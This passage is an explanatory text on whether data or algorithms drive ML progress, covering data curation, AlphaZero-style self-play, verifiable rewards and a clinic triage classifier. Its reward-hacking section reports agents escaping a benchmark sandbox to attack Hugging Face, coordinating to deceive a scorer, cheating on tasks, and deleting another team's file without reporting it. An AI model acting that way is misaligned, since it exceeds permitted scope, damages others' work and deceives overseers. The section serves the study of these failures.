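Patel and Han gave all the models the same tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and the same limit on how much text a model can process at once. They used five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 operations. Under a fixed budget, a larger model must train on less text, so they tried several sizes at each budget and used the one with the lowest loss on held-out text from the model's own training corpus. They also tuned the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. The final score was the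 average over ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

At 10^19 operations, the data improvements since 2019 gave a compute-efficiency gain of 12.0 and the recipe improvements a gain of 3.7.

Later corpora and recipes were not always better. The Pile, which came after OpenWebText and includes patents, court opinions, medical papers and computer code, did worse than it. The GPT-NeoX recipe did worse than the GPT-2 recipe at the largest budget, although it had a lower loss on a separate collection of educational text. Some recipes or corpora could therefore have ranked differently on another test.

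To see whether the two kinds of improvement depend on each other, Patel and Han fitted a simple formula to the 49 scores at a budget of 3.16 × 10^18:

```
score = overall average + effect of the recipe + effect of the corpus
```

The formula accounts for 88% of the variance in the scores (R squared = 0.88). A corpus that adds five points with one recipe will usually add about five with another. The remaining 12% of the variance contains both real interactions and random variation. With only one random seed per combination, there is no way to tell how much each contributes.

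### Why the gains don't multiply

If the two compute gains were independent, using the new corpus and the new recipe together would give a gain of 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44. Patel and Han also compared the 2019 pair directly with the 2025 pair and found a joint gain of 1.57 times per year, which compounds to about 15 over six years. Their error range of 1.49 to 1.65 per year gives totals from 11 to 20, all well short of 44. Compounding the yearly figures does not explain the gap, because the separate yearly gains of 1.51 for data and 1.24 for recipes compound to about 12 and 3.6, close to the reported 12.0 and 3.7.

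The shortfall matters for dividing the credit. If both separate gains start from the 2019 pair, the result depends on which change comes first:

| Order of the changes | Gain from data | Gain from recipe |
|---|---|---|
| New corpus first, then new recipe | 12.0 | 15 / 12.0 = 1.2 |
| New recipe first, then new corpus | 15 / 3.7 = 4.0 | 3.7 |

Data contribute nearly everything in the first order, while data and recipe contribute almost equally in the second. Averaging over both orders on a logarithmic scale gives about 7.0 for data and 2.1 for the recipe. Data contribute more in every version, but how much more depends on how the credit is divided, as it did when the practice divided up its errors.

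It may seem odd that the scores nearly add up while the gains fall so far short of multiplying. A constructed example shows how both can be true. Suppose the old recipe with the old corpus scores as follows:

| Budget | Score |
|---|---|
| 10^19 | 40 |
| 3.2 × 10^18 | 37 |
| 10^18 | 34 |
| 5 × 10^17 | 31 |

Suppose also that the new recipe adds 3 points at every budget, the new corpus adds 6, and both together add 9. With the new recipe alone, a model scores 40 at 3.2 × 10^18 operations, a gain of about 3.2. With the new corpus alone, it needs 10^18 operations, a gain of 10. With both, it needs 5 × 10^17, a gain of 20 rather than the 32 expected from multiplying the separate gains. The combined gain is smaller because scores with the old recipe and corpus fall faster at small budgets, so each added point reduces the computation needed by a smaller factor there.

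The gap may have other explanations. With both improvements, a model matches the old score with about a fifteenth of the original budget, and each improvement may help less at that scale. The new recipe and the cleaner text may also partly solve the same problems. Patel and Han expect the true uncertainty in the recipe gains to be larger than their error bars, because they could tune only a few settings. Their published results don't show which of these explains the gap.

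### What small models leave out

Patel and Han are cautious about applying their result to the largest models. Recent frontier runs used about 5 × 10^26 operations, 50 million times their largest budget. They also think the main contribution of newer recipes was to make such runs possible. As models and computer clusters grow, training can become unstable or run out of memory. A recipe that prevents this is indispensable for a huge model, but it shows no gain at 10^19 operations, where the problem hardly arises. The experiment also doesn't measure the benefit of changes that make a finished model cheaper to use.

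Most of the corpora are different selections from the same public web crawl, so the experiment measured the effect of curation rather than of new sources, such as solutions that companies pay experts to write. Different data might have performed best on tests of programming or hard problem-solving.

### The switch to transformers

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period and attributes most of the progress to a single algorithm. It compares transformers with LSTMs, the leading networks for text before 2017. An LSTM processes one token at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier ones, while a transformer can access each earlier token directly.

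They trained small networks of both kinds, with at most 29 million parameters, and measured how much computation each needed to reach the same loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much at a fairly high loss and 29 times as much at a lower one. Because the gap widened as training runs grew, they extended both curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for 2023:

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Natural logarithm | Share |
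|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 | 5.9 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 | 1.3 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 1.0 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 8.1 | 100% |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the gains multiply, and taking logarithms lets them be added. The second row refers to a correction in 2022, when researchers found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Gundlach and colleagues count this as an algorithmic improvement, but it could equally count as a data improvement, since the advice was to use more text per parameter.

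The 72% seems to contradict Patel and Han, but the two studies measured different things:

| | Patel and Han | Gundlach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2019 to 2025 | 2012 to 2023 |
| Budget for the main result | 10^19, tested | 1.3 × 10^22, extrapolated |
| Outcome | scores on easy tests | loss on held-out text |
| Datasets compared | seven | none |

The studies cover different periods, which explains most of the conflict between them. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so Patel and Han's baseline includes the largest improvement that Gundlach and colleagues found. The studies largely agree about the years after the switch to transformers. Gundlach and colleagues tested newer activation functions, position encodings, normalisation and optimizers, and most gave a gain of less than 2×. It can therefore be true both that the transformer was the most important change since 2012 and that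 data have mattered more since 2019.

The 72% is also a share of a total that leaves out data. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from better data at 3 or less, based on other people's work, and considered that figure too uncertain to include. Adding a data gain of 3 to the total would lower the transformer's share to 64%, and adding Patel and Han's 12.0 would lower it to 55%. (This is only an illustration, because one study measured loss and the other measured test scores.)

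The transformer's gain of 352 depends on a long extrapolation. According to Epoch AI's discussion of the paper's first version, the LSTM runs used fewer than 10^17 operations, so the 2023 figure lies about five orders of magnitude beyond them. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have scaled better. But when they changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, the first two rows still made up most of the total.

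They also found that gains within the recipe do not multiply. Multiplying the separate gains in going from an LSTM to a modern transformer gives 21.7, but the actual joint gain was 7.9. So the similar shortfall in Patel and Han's results may not be specific to data.

Some later recipe changes may help large models more than small ones. One is the mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each token. Gundlach and colleagues count it as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies with much larger estimates, sevenfold at 10^22 operations and twentyfold at 10^20. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with compute, so an experiment that stops at 10^19 operations would miss much of it.

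Nanochat, a small program that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, costs about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a factor of roughly 600. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, suggests that this might break down into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for more efficient use of the hardware and 8 for better data. The essay offers these four factors as a plausible guess, since only the total has been measured. They are compatible with Patel and Han's finding that data mattered most, followed by the recipe.

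### Contests in which only the data change

In *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023), participants compete by choosing training data, whereas most machine-learning contests, including ImageNet's, give everyone the same data and compare algorithms. Participants receive 12.8 billion pairs of pictures and captions from the web and choose which to keep. A standard program then trains a CLIP model on their selection. CLIP learns to match pictures with text, so it can sort pictures into categories given only the categories' names. The organisers also fix the total number of examples used in training, so smaller selections are repeated more times.

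Their own best selection, DataComp-1B, kept 1.4 billion pairs. It did better on ImageNet than the datasets people had used before:

| Training data | Model | Computation | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B (public) | standard | 1 | 73.1% |
| OpenAI's private collection | standard | 1 | 75.5% |
| DataComp-1B | standard | 1 | 79.2% |
| LAION-2B | larger | 9 | 78.5% |

Nine times the computation and a larger model did not quite make up for the weaker data.

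*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) sets up the same kind of contest, known as DCLM, for language models. Its pool holds 240 trillion tokens of web text. Participants can train models at five scales, from 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and 53 tests measure the results.

The organisers ran 416 experiments to find a good way to build a dataset. Extracting text from web pages with tools that drop menus and copyright notices, rather than using the crawl's ready-made text files, raised the average score on 22 of the tests by at least 2.5 points. On this average, 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect. The organisers then removed spam and duplicates, and used a simple classifier to keep the 10% of documents that most resembled a set of good examples.

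The choice of good examples strongly affected the language model's score. The model scored 35.7 when the examples were Wikipedia articles, and 41.0 when they were instructions and answers plus popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. Li and colleagues also found that human judgements of a document's quality had little value for picking training text.

Their largest model got 64% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Llama 3 8B, a model of similar size, got 66% with 6.6 times as much computation. This comparison isn't controlled, because the two also differ in their recipes. Li and colleagues did, however, run a small crossed experiment with three datasets and five combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a setting that keeps parameters small):

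| Settings | C4 | RedPajama | DCLM-Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 23.7 | 25.7 | 30.2 |
| Learning rate × 0.1 | 22.1 | 23.0 | 26.3 |
| Learning rate × 10 | 22.7 | 26.0 | 29.0 |
| Weight decay × 0.1 | 21.8 | 23.0 | 28.3 |
| Weight decay × 10 | 21.8 | 22.5 | 27.1 |

The datasets rank in the same order in every row. DCLM-Baseline with its worst settings beats both of the other datasets with their best. The order also stayed much the same when Li and colleagues replaced the transformer with Mamba. These results support a moderate version of Betker's claim about datasets, but not his use of the word "nothing".

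A second experiment, with larger models, crossed the classifier filter with a better learning rate and weight decay:

| | Average over 22 tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.3 | 25.4% |
| Filter only | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| Better settings only | 39.7 | 25.5% |
| Both | 44.1 | 38.3% |

On MMLU, the two improvements seem to have made each other more effective, although Li and colleagues describe them as independent and say they stack. The filter alone added 3.8 points and the settings alone added 0.1, but together they added 12.9. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and a model may need both improvements before it beats that. Data and recipe can therefore reinforce each other on one measure and overlap on another, and neither pattern holds in general.

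A contest with a fixed training recipe can show how much data matter, but not whether they matter more than the algorithm, because entrants cannot change the algorithm. Comparing the two still requires experiments that cross different datasets with different algorithms.

### Filtering for larger models

Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters most for small models, which have little capacity for useless data. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested this by training models of different sizes on 670 million tokens of raw web text and on five filtered versions of it. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions than on the raw text. Models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the raw text, given enough passes through it.

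Their large models even learned from documents whose words the researchers had shuffled. A shuffled page about France still has "Paris" near "France". Filtering saves computation but throws away information that a large model could have used with enough training.

The compute needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text rises quickly with the amount of text. For DCLM's whole pool, Mohri and colleagues project that unfiltered text would outperform text selected by one standard filter at around 10^30 operations, about 2,000 times the compute used in recent frontier runs. Filtering is therefore still useful, but the best filter depends on the size of the run. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that keeping the top 3% of the text works best at 10^20 operations, and projects that the top 30% would work best at 10^23.

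The gain of 12.0 from data may therefore be smaller for frontier models. Data would still matter for them, since Mohri and colleagues also expect some text to do harm at any model size. A model trained on many statements that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn the wrong capital, which is the same problem as a nurse's systematic error. Mohri and colleagues found few such contradictions in a small sample of web pages on exam topics.

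### Better data for which test?

A score for "quality" sounds general, but it depends on the examples that someone chose as good. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) studies filters like DCLM's and finds that they favour the good examples that look least like the raw web text. So a high score may partly mean "unlike an ordinary web page". Li and colleagues chose their good examples by trying several kinds and seeing which gave the best benchmark results. (Removing overlaps with MMLU's questions from their corpus did not lower the model's score, so leaked test questions do not explain those results.)

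*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* describes what happens when researchers aim at benchmarks openly. They ranked web documents by similarity to practice questions from chosen benchmarks, kept the top 10%, and trained models of the same size on the same amount of text:

| How they chose the text | Average on ten common benchmarks | Average on 39 others |
|---|---|---|
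| DCLM's filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| Similarity to the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Similarity to the 39 others | 65.0 | 46.4 |

Choosing training text to suit the ten common benchmarks raised scores on those ten and lowered them on the rest. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people target it. Targeting a single benchmark had a much stronger effect. In a smaller run, training on text chosen to resemble MMLU's questions led to a score of 53.0% on MMLU, while training on text chosen for a test of guessing the last word of a passage led to 26.2%, barely better than chance.

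These results are good evidence that the choice of text determines what a model is good for, but they also give reason to doubt any general ranking of corpora. The classifier behind UltraFineWeb learned to predict which text improves a model, and someone had to measure that improvement with particular tests. If those tests resembled Patel and Han's multiple-choice questions, part of the 12.0 reflects a closer match between the corpus and the test. The Pile's poor result also suggests that this match matters, since patents and court opinions help little with everyday questions.

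Patel and Han could check this by testing the same 49 models on subjects that the makers of the newer corpora did not target. A closer match would still help a developer whose users ask questions like those in the benchmarks, but a developer whose users draft patents might do better with the Pile.

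## Learning from experience and automated data selection

A developer who chooses between the Pile and UltraFineWeb is comparing collections of text that people wrote, using tests that people set. If a system could generate its own examples and a program could check them, the human role in designing data might be only temporary.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for expecting this is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), by one of the founders of reinforcement learning. It looks back over 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit computation beat methods built on researchers' knowledge of the subject by a large margin, because computing power keeps getting cheaper. While computing power is fixed, adding their own knowledge is one of the few ways researchers can improve a program. A few years later, far more computing power is available, and programs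 built on that knowledge are often badly suited to using it.

| Field | What researchers built in | What did better |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | understanding of the game's special structure | very deep search, which beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Go | human knowledge, to avoid having to search | search, plus learning from games a program plays against itself |
| Speech recognition | knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract | statistical models, and later deep learning |
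| Vision | edges, simple solid shapes and hand-designed features | convolutional networks |

Sutton concludes that search and learning are the two kinds of method that keep improving as computing power grows.

Knowledge and computation are less cleanly divided than they appear in the table. Deep Blue, the 1997 chess program, also had many hand-written rules for judging positions, which its makers tuned with a grandmaster's help. In speech and vision, people stopped putting knowledge into the program but kept putting it into the data. Speech recognisers learned from recordings that people had transcribed, and AlexNet learned from photographs that people had sorted. These cases are evidence against designing features by hand, but not against designing data. Go is harder to reconcile with the view that human design decides what a system is good for, because the programs that mastered it eventually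 generated their own examples.

### How AlphaZero makes its own labels

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi without records of human games. An earlier DeepMind program, AlphaGo, had started by imitating strong human players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, skipped that stage and beat AlphaGo.

AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each legal move, along with a value between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win) for the player whose turn it is. The network starts with random parameters, so at first its outputs are useless. Training repeats four steps:

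1. In each position, the program explores hundreds of possible continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly or that it has rarely tried, and uses the network's values to judge where they lead.
2. It counts how often the search tried each move, and usually plays one that the search tried often.
3. It plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine who won.
4. It adjusts the network so that the move probabilities get closer to the search counts, and the values get closer to the final result.

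As a constructed example, suppose the network gives three legal moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and rates the position at 0.2. Out of 800 explorations, the search tries the moves 250, 500 and 50 times, and the player to move goes on to win. The labels for this position are then 31.25%, 62.5% and 6.25% for the moves, and 1 for the value. The loss adds the two kinds of error:

```
loss = (z − v)² − Σ π ln p
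```

Here z is the result of the game, v is the network's value, π is the search's share for each move and p is the network's probability for it. The full formula also has a small term that keeps the parameters from growing large. In the example, the loss is 0.64 + 1.06 = 1.70.

The search counts make good labels because looking ahead reveals things that the network's first guess misses, such as a piece that is about to be lost. After the network learns from these labels, the next search starts from better guesses and produces better labels.

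In the error table's terms, a board game is close to ideal. The label is who won, which is what the player cares about, so there is no proxy gap. The position determines the result under perfect play, so the floor is zero. Nearly all the error therefore lies in the fitting gap and the family gap, which a better algorithm or more computation can close. But a shift gap can still appear. In 2022, researchers trained an opponent that regularly beat KataGo, a Go program that learned from self-play and usually beats the best human players. The opponent steered games into a kind of position that KataGo misjudged.

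### Answers that a program can check

Language models can learn in a similar way when a program can check their answers. A developer gives the model a problem, such as a calculation with a known result or a programming task with automatic tests, and has it write, say, eight solutions. The program scores each solution 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Suppose two of the eight solutions are right, so the average score is 0.25. The right solutions score 0.75 above the average and the wrong ones 0.25 below it. GRPO, a common version of the method, rescales these differences and uses them as weights. Training then makes the tokens in the right solutions more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable. Nobody has to write a correct solution or mark the error in a wrong one.

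If all eight solutions are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 0.8% chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries, compared with 63% in 1,000 tries. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an online essay, gives this as the reason developers also need huge numbers of worked examples by human experts. It estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write sample answers and rubrics (marking criteria). The model then makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

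With a good checker, a system can achieve a lot from a modest number of human examples. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) reports that DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians, then generated another 100 million by interacting with a proof checker. AlphaProof became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

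AlphaProof's checker, Lean, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. In November 2026, people proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, noted the announcement of the proof, which is written in Lean. Claude had no correct human proof to imitate, but Lean can check every line of a new proof without a person reading it.

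People did have to supply the formal statement. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement, but not that the statement matches what mathematicians mean by "the Riemann hypothesis". Experts can easily check that here because the statement is short. For a claim like "this program keeps patients' records private", finding the right formal statement might be most of the work.

### Rewards from the world

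Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Sutton want to extend learning from experience well beyond games and proofs. They argue that developers have used up most of the human data that could improve a strong system, or soon will, and that imitation cannot produce discoveries. For example, an agent trained only on expert answers from 300 years ago might have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms, but people needed experiments to get beyond Newton's physics.

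Expert ratings have a similar limit. An expert who judges an agent's plan before anyone tries it will reject good ideas that the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton therefore prefer "grounded rewards", which come from the consequences of an action. For example, the reward for a cake recipe could come from someone who ate the cake rather than a cook who judged the recipe. A health assistant's reward might be based on the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity.

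They accept that a single fixed signal would not make a useful general assistant. They sketch a design in which a second network combines the available measurements into one number according to the user's goal, and developers adjust that network when users are dissatisfied. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of learning from experience. They concede that earlier systems of this kind succeeded in simulators with precisely defined rewards but did not extend to open-ended problems. They also acknowledge that their scheme does not guarantee a perfect match with what people want.

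### A reward is also a measurement

Even when the signal comes from the world, somebody has to decide what to measure, and the measure is still a proxy, so every question about construct validity applies to it. A person's resting heart rate falls with exercise, but it also falls with certain blood-pressure drugs. If the practice rewards a phone agent whenever a caller does not ring again within two days, the agent could earn the reward by giving good advice or by being so unpleasant that callers don't want to ring again.

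A bad proxy can do more harm as a reward than as a label. The algorithm that predicted medical costs reproduced a flaw already in its records. A system that learns by trial and error can also find flaws no one has recorded, because it keeps trying new actions and repeats those that score well.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Instances are hard to count because human inspectors and language-model judges can both be unreliable. Efroni therefore plants exploitable flaws in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one.

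In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

The security start-up Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for 20 models in December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Here are nine of the models, with some of the figures from Faisal:

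| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. The rates are imprecise, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so the order near the top is uncertain. But chance cannot explain the difference between 4% and 60%.

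The differences between models in the table may have causes other than how well companies design their rewards. The models also differ in their training text, their recipes and perhaps their size. Some developers may have trained more directly against cheating, and some models may recognise tests more often. Even models from the same company cheat at very different rates. The spread shows that cheating at the highest rates is avoidable, but not what caused the differences. To find out, a developer could train copies of one model, some with sound checkers and some with faulty ones, and then give them all the same test.

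The definition of cheating also affects the rates. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. It uses a language model to search the record of each run for such actions. The model can miss some, so AISI treats its rates as lower bounds.

### Knowledge that enters with the text

*The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, a 2026 ICLR Blogposts essay, disputes that language models are a triumph for Sutton's lesson, even though they apply a general method with enormous computation. Sutton warned researchers against building their own knowledge into programs, but his warning does not cover knowledge that other people put into the training data.

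The essay attributes the problem to the comparison with board games. A Go program can generate as many games as it needs and choose which positions to study, and every result is equally reliable. Developers who train on text can only use what people have already written, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. In the early decades of AI, programmers wrote hundreds of patterns by hand. The essay argues that developers who select training text to suit particular benchmarks are doing something similar, except that they supply hundreds of examples of each pattern.

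Sutton partly agrees. In a podcast interview that the essay quotes, he said that language models use massive computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He left open whether systems that learn from experience will replace them. People who cite language models as proof of the bitter lesson therefore claim more than Sutton does.

The essay also argues that artificial text does not close the loophole, because the model that writes it learned from people. This argument is convincing for subjects such as history or good manners, where the model has to learn human knowledge and opinion. It is much less convincing for mathematics. AlphaProof first learned from people, but a checker with no human opinions about which proofs look right then tested the proofs it generated.

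According to the essay, learning from experience has a practical drawback in tasks that involve the public. A company could let its customer-service chatbot learn by trial and error on real customers, but those customers would suffer from its mistakes.

### Does curation need people?

Developers already leave most decisions about individual web pages to programs. A trained quality filter, of the kind used to build DCLM's corpus, works in four steps:

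1. Someone collects a pile of documents that count as good and a pile of ordinary web pages.
2. A simple classifier learns a weight for each word and each pair of neighbouring words. The weight is positive if the word or pair is typical of the good pile, and negative if it is typical of the ordinary one.
3. For each new page, the classifier averages the weights and turns the result into a probability that the page came from the good pile. With a common formula, an average of 1.2 gives 77% and an average of −2 gives 12%.
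4. The developer scores every page in the collection and keeps, say, the top 10%.

One filter can sort trillions of words because nobody has to read the pages. But people still chose the examples of good text used to train the filter, and that choice strongly affected the scores of DCLM's models.

A program could also choose the pile. It could try many piles, train a small model on the text that each resulting filter selects, and keep the pile whose model scores best on a benchmark. The benchmark would then determine what counts as good text. A program could write the benchmark as well, but someone would have to establish that a high score on it means something to users. Automating each stage reduces human work but gives more influence to the few decisions that people still make.

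Automation also makes reusing one test more dangerous. Suppose that 416 filters, one for each of the DCLM organisers' experiments, were all equally good. If chance moved their scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best would still appear about 1.5 points better than average. With 100,000 automated experiments, this apparent advantage would grow to about 2.2 points. An automated researcher therefore needs fresh tests even more than a human one does.

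### AI systems as designers of experiments

Data experiments suit AI agents well because each one produces a numerical score. An agent could propose a filter, train a small model, check the score and try again without waiting for a person. It is harder to say whether AI systems could take over the rest of data design, including the demonstrations, the tests and the choice of what to teach.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers this while asking whether AI systems that do AI research would make progress faster and faster. It distinguishes shortages of quantity (more data of the same kind), quality (better examples of the same skills) and coverage (examples of skills missing from the data altogether). A shortage of coverage could delay the automation of AI research, because there is a great deal of computer code to learn from but few records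 of how good researchers decide what is worth trying. Developers might have to record researchers' screens or build practice environments for most parts of the job.

Forethought expects that once AI systems match human researchers, they will write tests and marking criteria, build training environments, and produce good demonstrations by thinking for a long time. Until now, improving data has mostly meant bringing it closer to the best work people can do. Filters remove text far below that level, and companies pay experts for examples near it. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. There are no examples above the human level to collect, so AI systems would have to create them.

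Forethought thinks this would be harder but possible, since it is easier to set a difficult problem and verify the answer than to solve it. That holds for proofs and many programs. But the value of a research plan might become clear only after a year's work, and a plan that succeeds may have been lucky.

Another difficulty is that a technique an AI system invented last week would come with almost no explanations to learn from. Today's models learned about the transformer from the millions of posts, tutorials and programs that people have written about it. Forethought expects that developers could solve this problem with artificial examples and better learning methods, though this would take some time. It would be surprised if all these problems together more than doubled the time that the acceleration takes. This forecast is based on reasoning, and no experiment has tested it.

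To test current abilities, Epoch AI had models do its own staff's work. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the marking criteria on average. They held the models to the standards they expect of human work because ordinary benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models for those benchmarks.

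A second round in November 2026 included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of standard benchmarks.

The test covered a few tasks at one organisation, and planning and writing up research differ from running hundreds of small training experiments. Agents may therefore be ready to run data experiments well before they can be trusted to decide what to measure.

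### Where a valid check is cheap

How much human labelling a system needs depends largely on whether someone can check its output cheaply and validly:

| Task | Available check | What people still have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Playing Go | the rules of the game | the rules |
| Proving theorems | a proof checker | the formal statement |
| Writing software | automatic tests, which can miss faults | the tests and the purpose of the program |
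| Selecting training text | a small model's benchmark scores | benchmarks that reflect what users need |
| Deciding which callers need a doctor | a panel of doctors, or what happens to the caller later | the definition of urgency, the measurement and most of the labels |

In Go and formal mathematics, computation can replace nearly all the human labels, and a better algorithm or more computing power directly improves results. Software fits this pattern only partly, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong.

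The choice of what to measure is still the practice's main constraint. AlphaProof generated 100 million proofs. The practice takes 10,000 calls in a winter, so it would need 10,000 winters to make as many attempts, and a wrong attempt could leave a seriously ill person without a doctor. The treatment that followed would also affect the result of each attempt.

Scheduling the practice's appointments is much better suited to trial and error. Once someone has decided who needs to be seen and for how long, a program can try millions of ways to fit the appointments into the diary, checking each time that no doctor has two patients at once.

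## Deciding where effort on a classifier's reliability should go

The program that sorts the practice's callers still missorts a quarter of them, and the practice has a limited budget to improve it. It could pay for better labels, more calls, different calls or a better learning algorithm. Five fairly cheap checks help show which of these would improve the program most.

### Five checks

1. Relabel a random sample. A panel of doctors rereads a few hundred training calls without seeing the nurses' decisions. If the panel often disagrees with the nurses, the labels need work. If the doctors disagree with each other just as often, the practice hasn't defined urgency clearly enough, and it is too early to pay for more labels.
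2. Plot the error against the amount of data. The practice trains the same program on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 records and tests each version on the same held-out calls. If the error is still falling at 8,000, more calls of the same kind will help. If the curve is flat, the limit lies in the features, the labels or the model family.
3. Hold the data fixed and change the learner. If a more flexible method does clearly better, the old one was too simple. If several very different methods end up with about the same error, the features or the labels are probably to blame.
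4. Hold the learner fixed and change the data. The practice can add a feature, use the panel's labels, or swap some records for calls from other surgeries. It should keep the number of records the same, so that quantity plays no part. The change that lowers the error most shows what the data lack.
5. Test on freshly collected cases. These should come from wherever people will use the program, with careful labels. If the error is much higher than on the held-out records, the likely causes are dataset bias and shortcuts.

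Each comparison needs several runs with different random seeds, because underspecification can make two runs of one algorithm behave differently.

The test on fresh cases can mislead if those cases are harder. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with realistic distribution shifts, describes a program that learns to find heads of wheat in photographs of European fields and is then tested on North American ones. If the North American wheat grows more densely, even a program trained on those fields would do worse than the European score suggests. *WILDS* therefore compares the program with a second version, trained on a mixture that included North American pictures, using the same kind of test pictures for both. The second version scored 63.3% and the first 49.6%, so about 14 points of the error came from the change of fields and not from the difficulty of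 the pictures.

### Spending £20,000

Here is a constructed case. The practice has £20,000, and a verdict from the panel costs £5 per call. It spends the first £5,000 on 1,000 verdicts, for 400 of its winter calls and 600 fresh summer calls from across the region. A nurse also gives a decision on each fresh call. The checks then produce these results:

- The panel disagrees with the nurses on 48 of the 400 winter calls (12%), and 39 of those 48 date from days when the diary was full.
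- With 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 training records, the error on held-out winter calls is 12.7%, 11.0%, 9.8% and 9.0%.
- The best of three other learners gets 8.1% of the winter calls wrong instead of 9.0%.
- On the fresh calls, the program is wrong 25% of the time by the panel's verdicts and 16% by the nurses' decisions.
- When 300 of the fresh calls replace winter records in training, with extra weight, the error on the other 300 falls from 16% to 10% by the nurses' decisions.

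The proxy gap is therefore about 9 points (25 − 16) and the shift gap about 7 (16 − 9), each give or take roughly 3 points. The last result shows that the summer calls are not much harder in themselves.

The four errors on the learning curve fit a simple formula, where n is the number of training records:

```
error = 7 + 2 × √(8,000 / n)
```

To compare ways of spending the remaining £15,000, the practice takes the error from this formula and adds whichever gaps would remain:

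| Purchase | Training calls | Error from the formula | Proxy gap | Shift gap | Expected error in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8,000 | 9.0 | 9 | 7 | 25.0% |
| The better learner | 8,000 | 8.1 (measured) | 9 | 7 | 24.1% |
| 15,000 more winter calls at £1 | 23,000 | 8.2 | 9 | 7 | 24.2% |
| 5,000 regional calls with nurses' labels at £3 | 5,000 | 9.5 | 9 | 0 | 18.5% |
| Panel labels for 3,000 winter calls at £5 | 3,000 | 10.3 | 0 | 7 | 17.3% |
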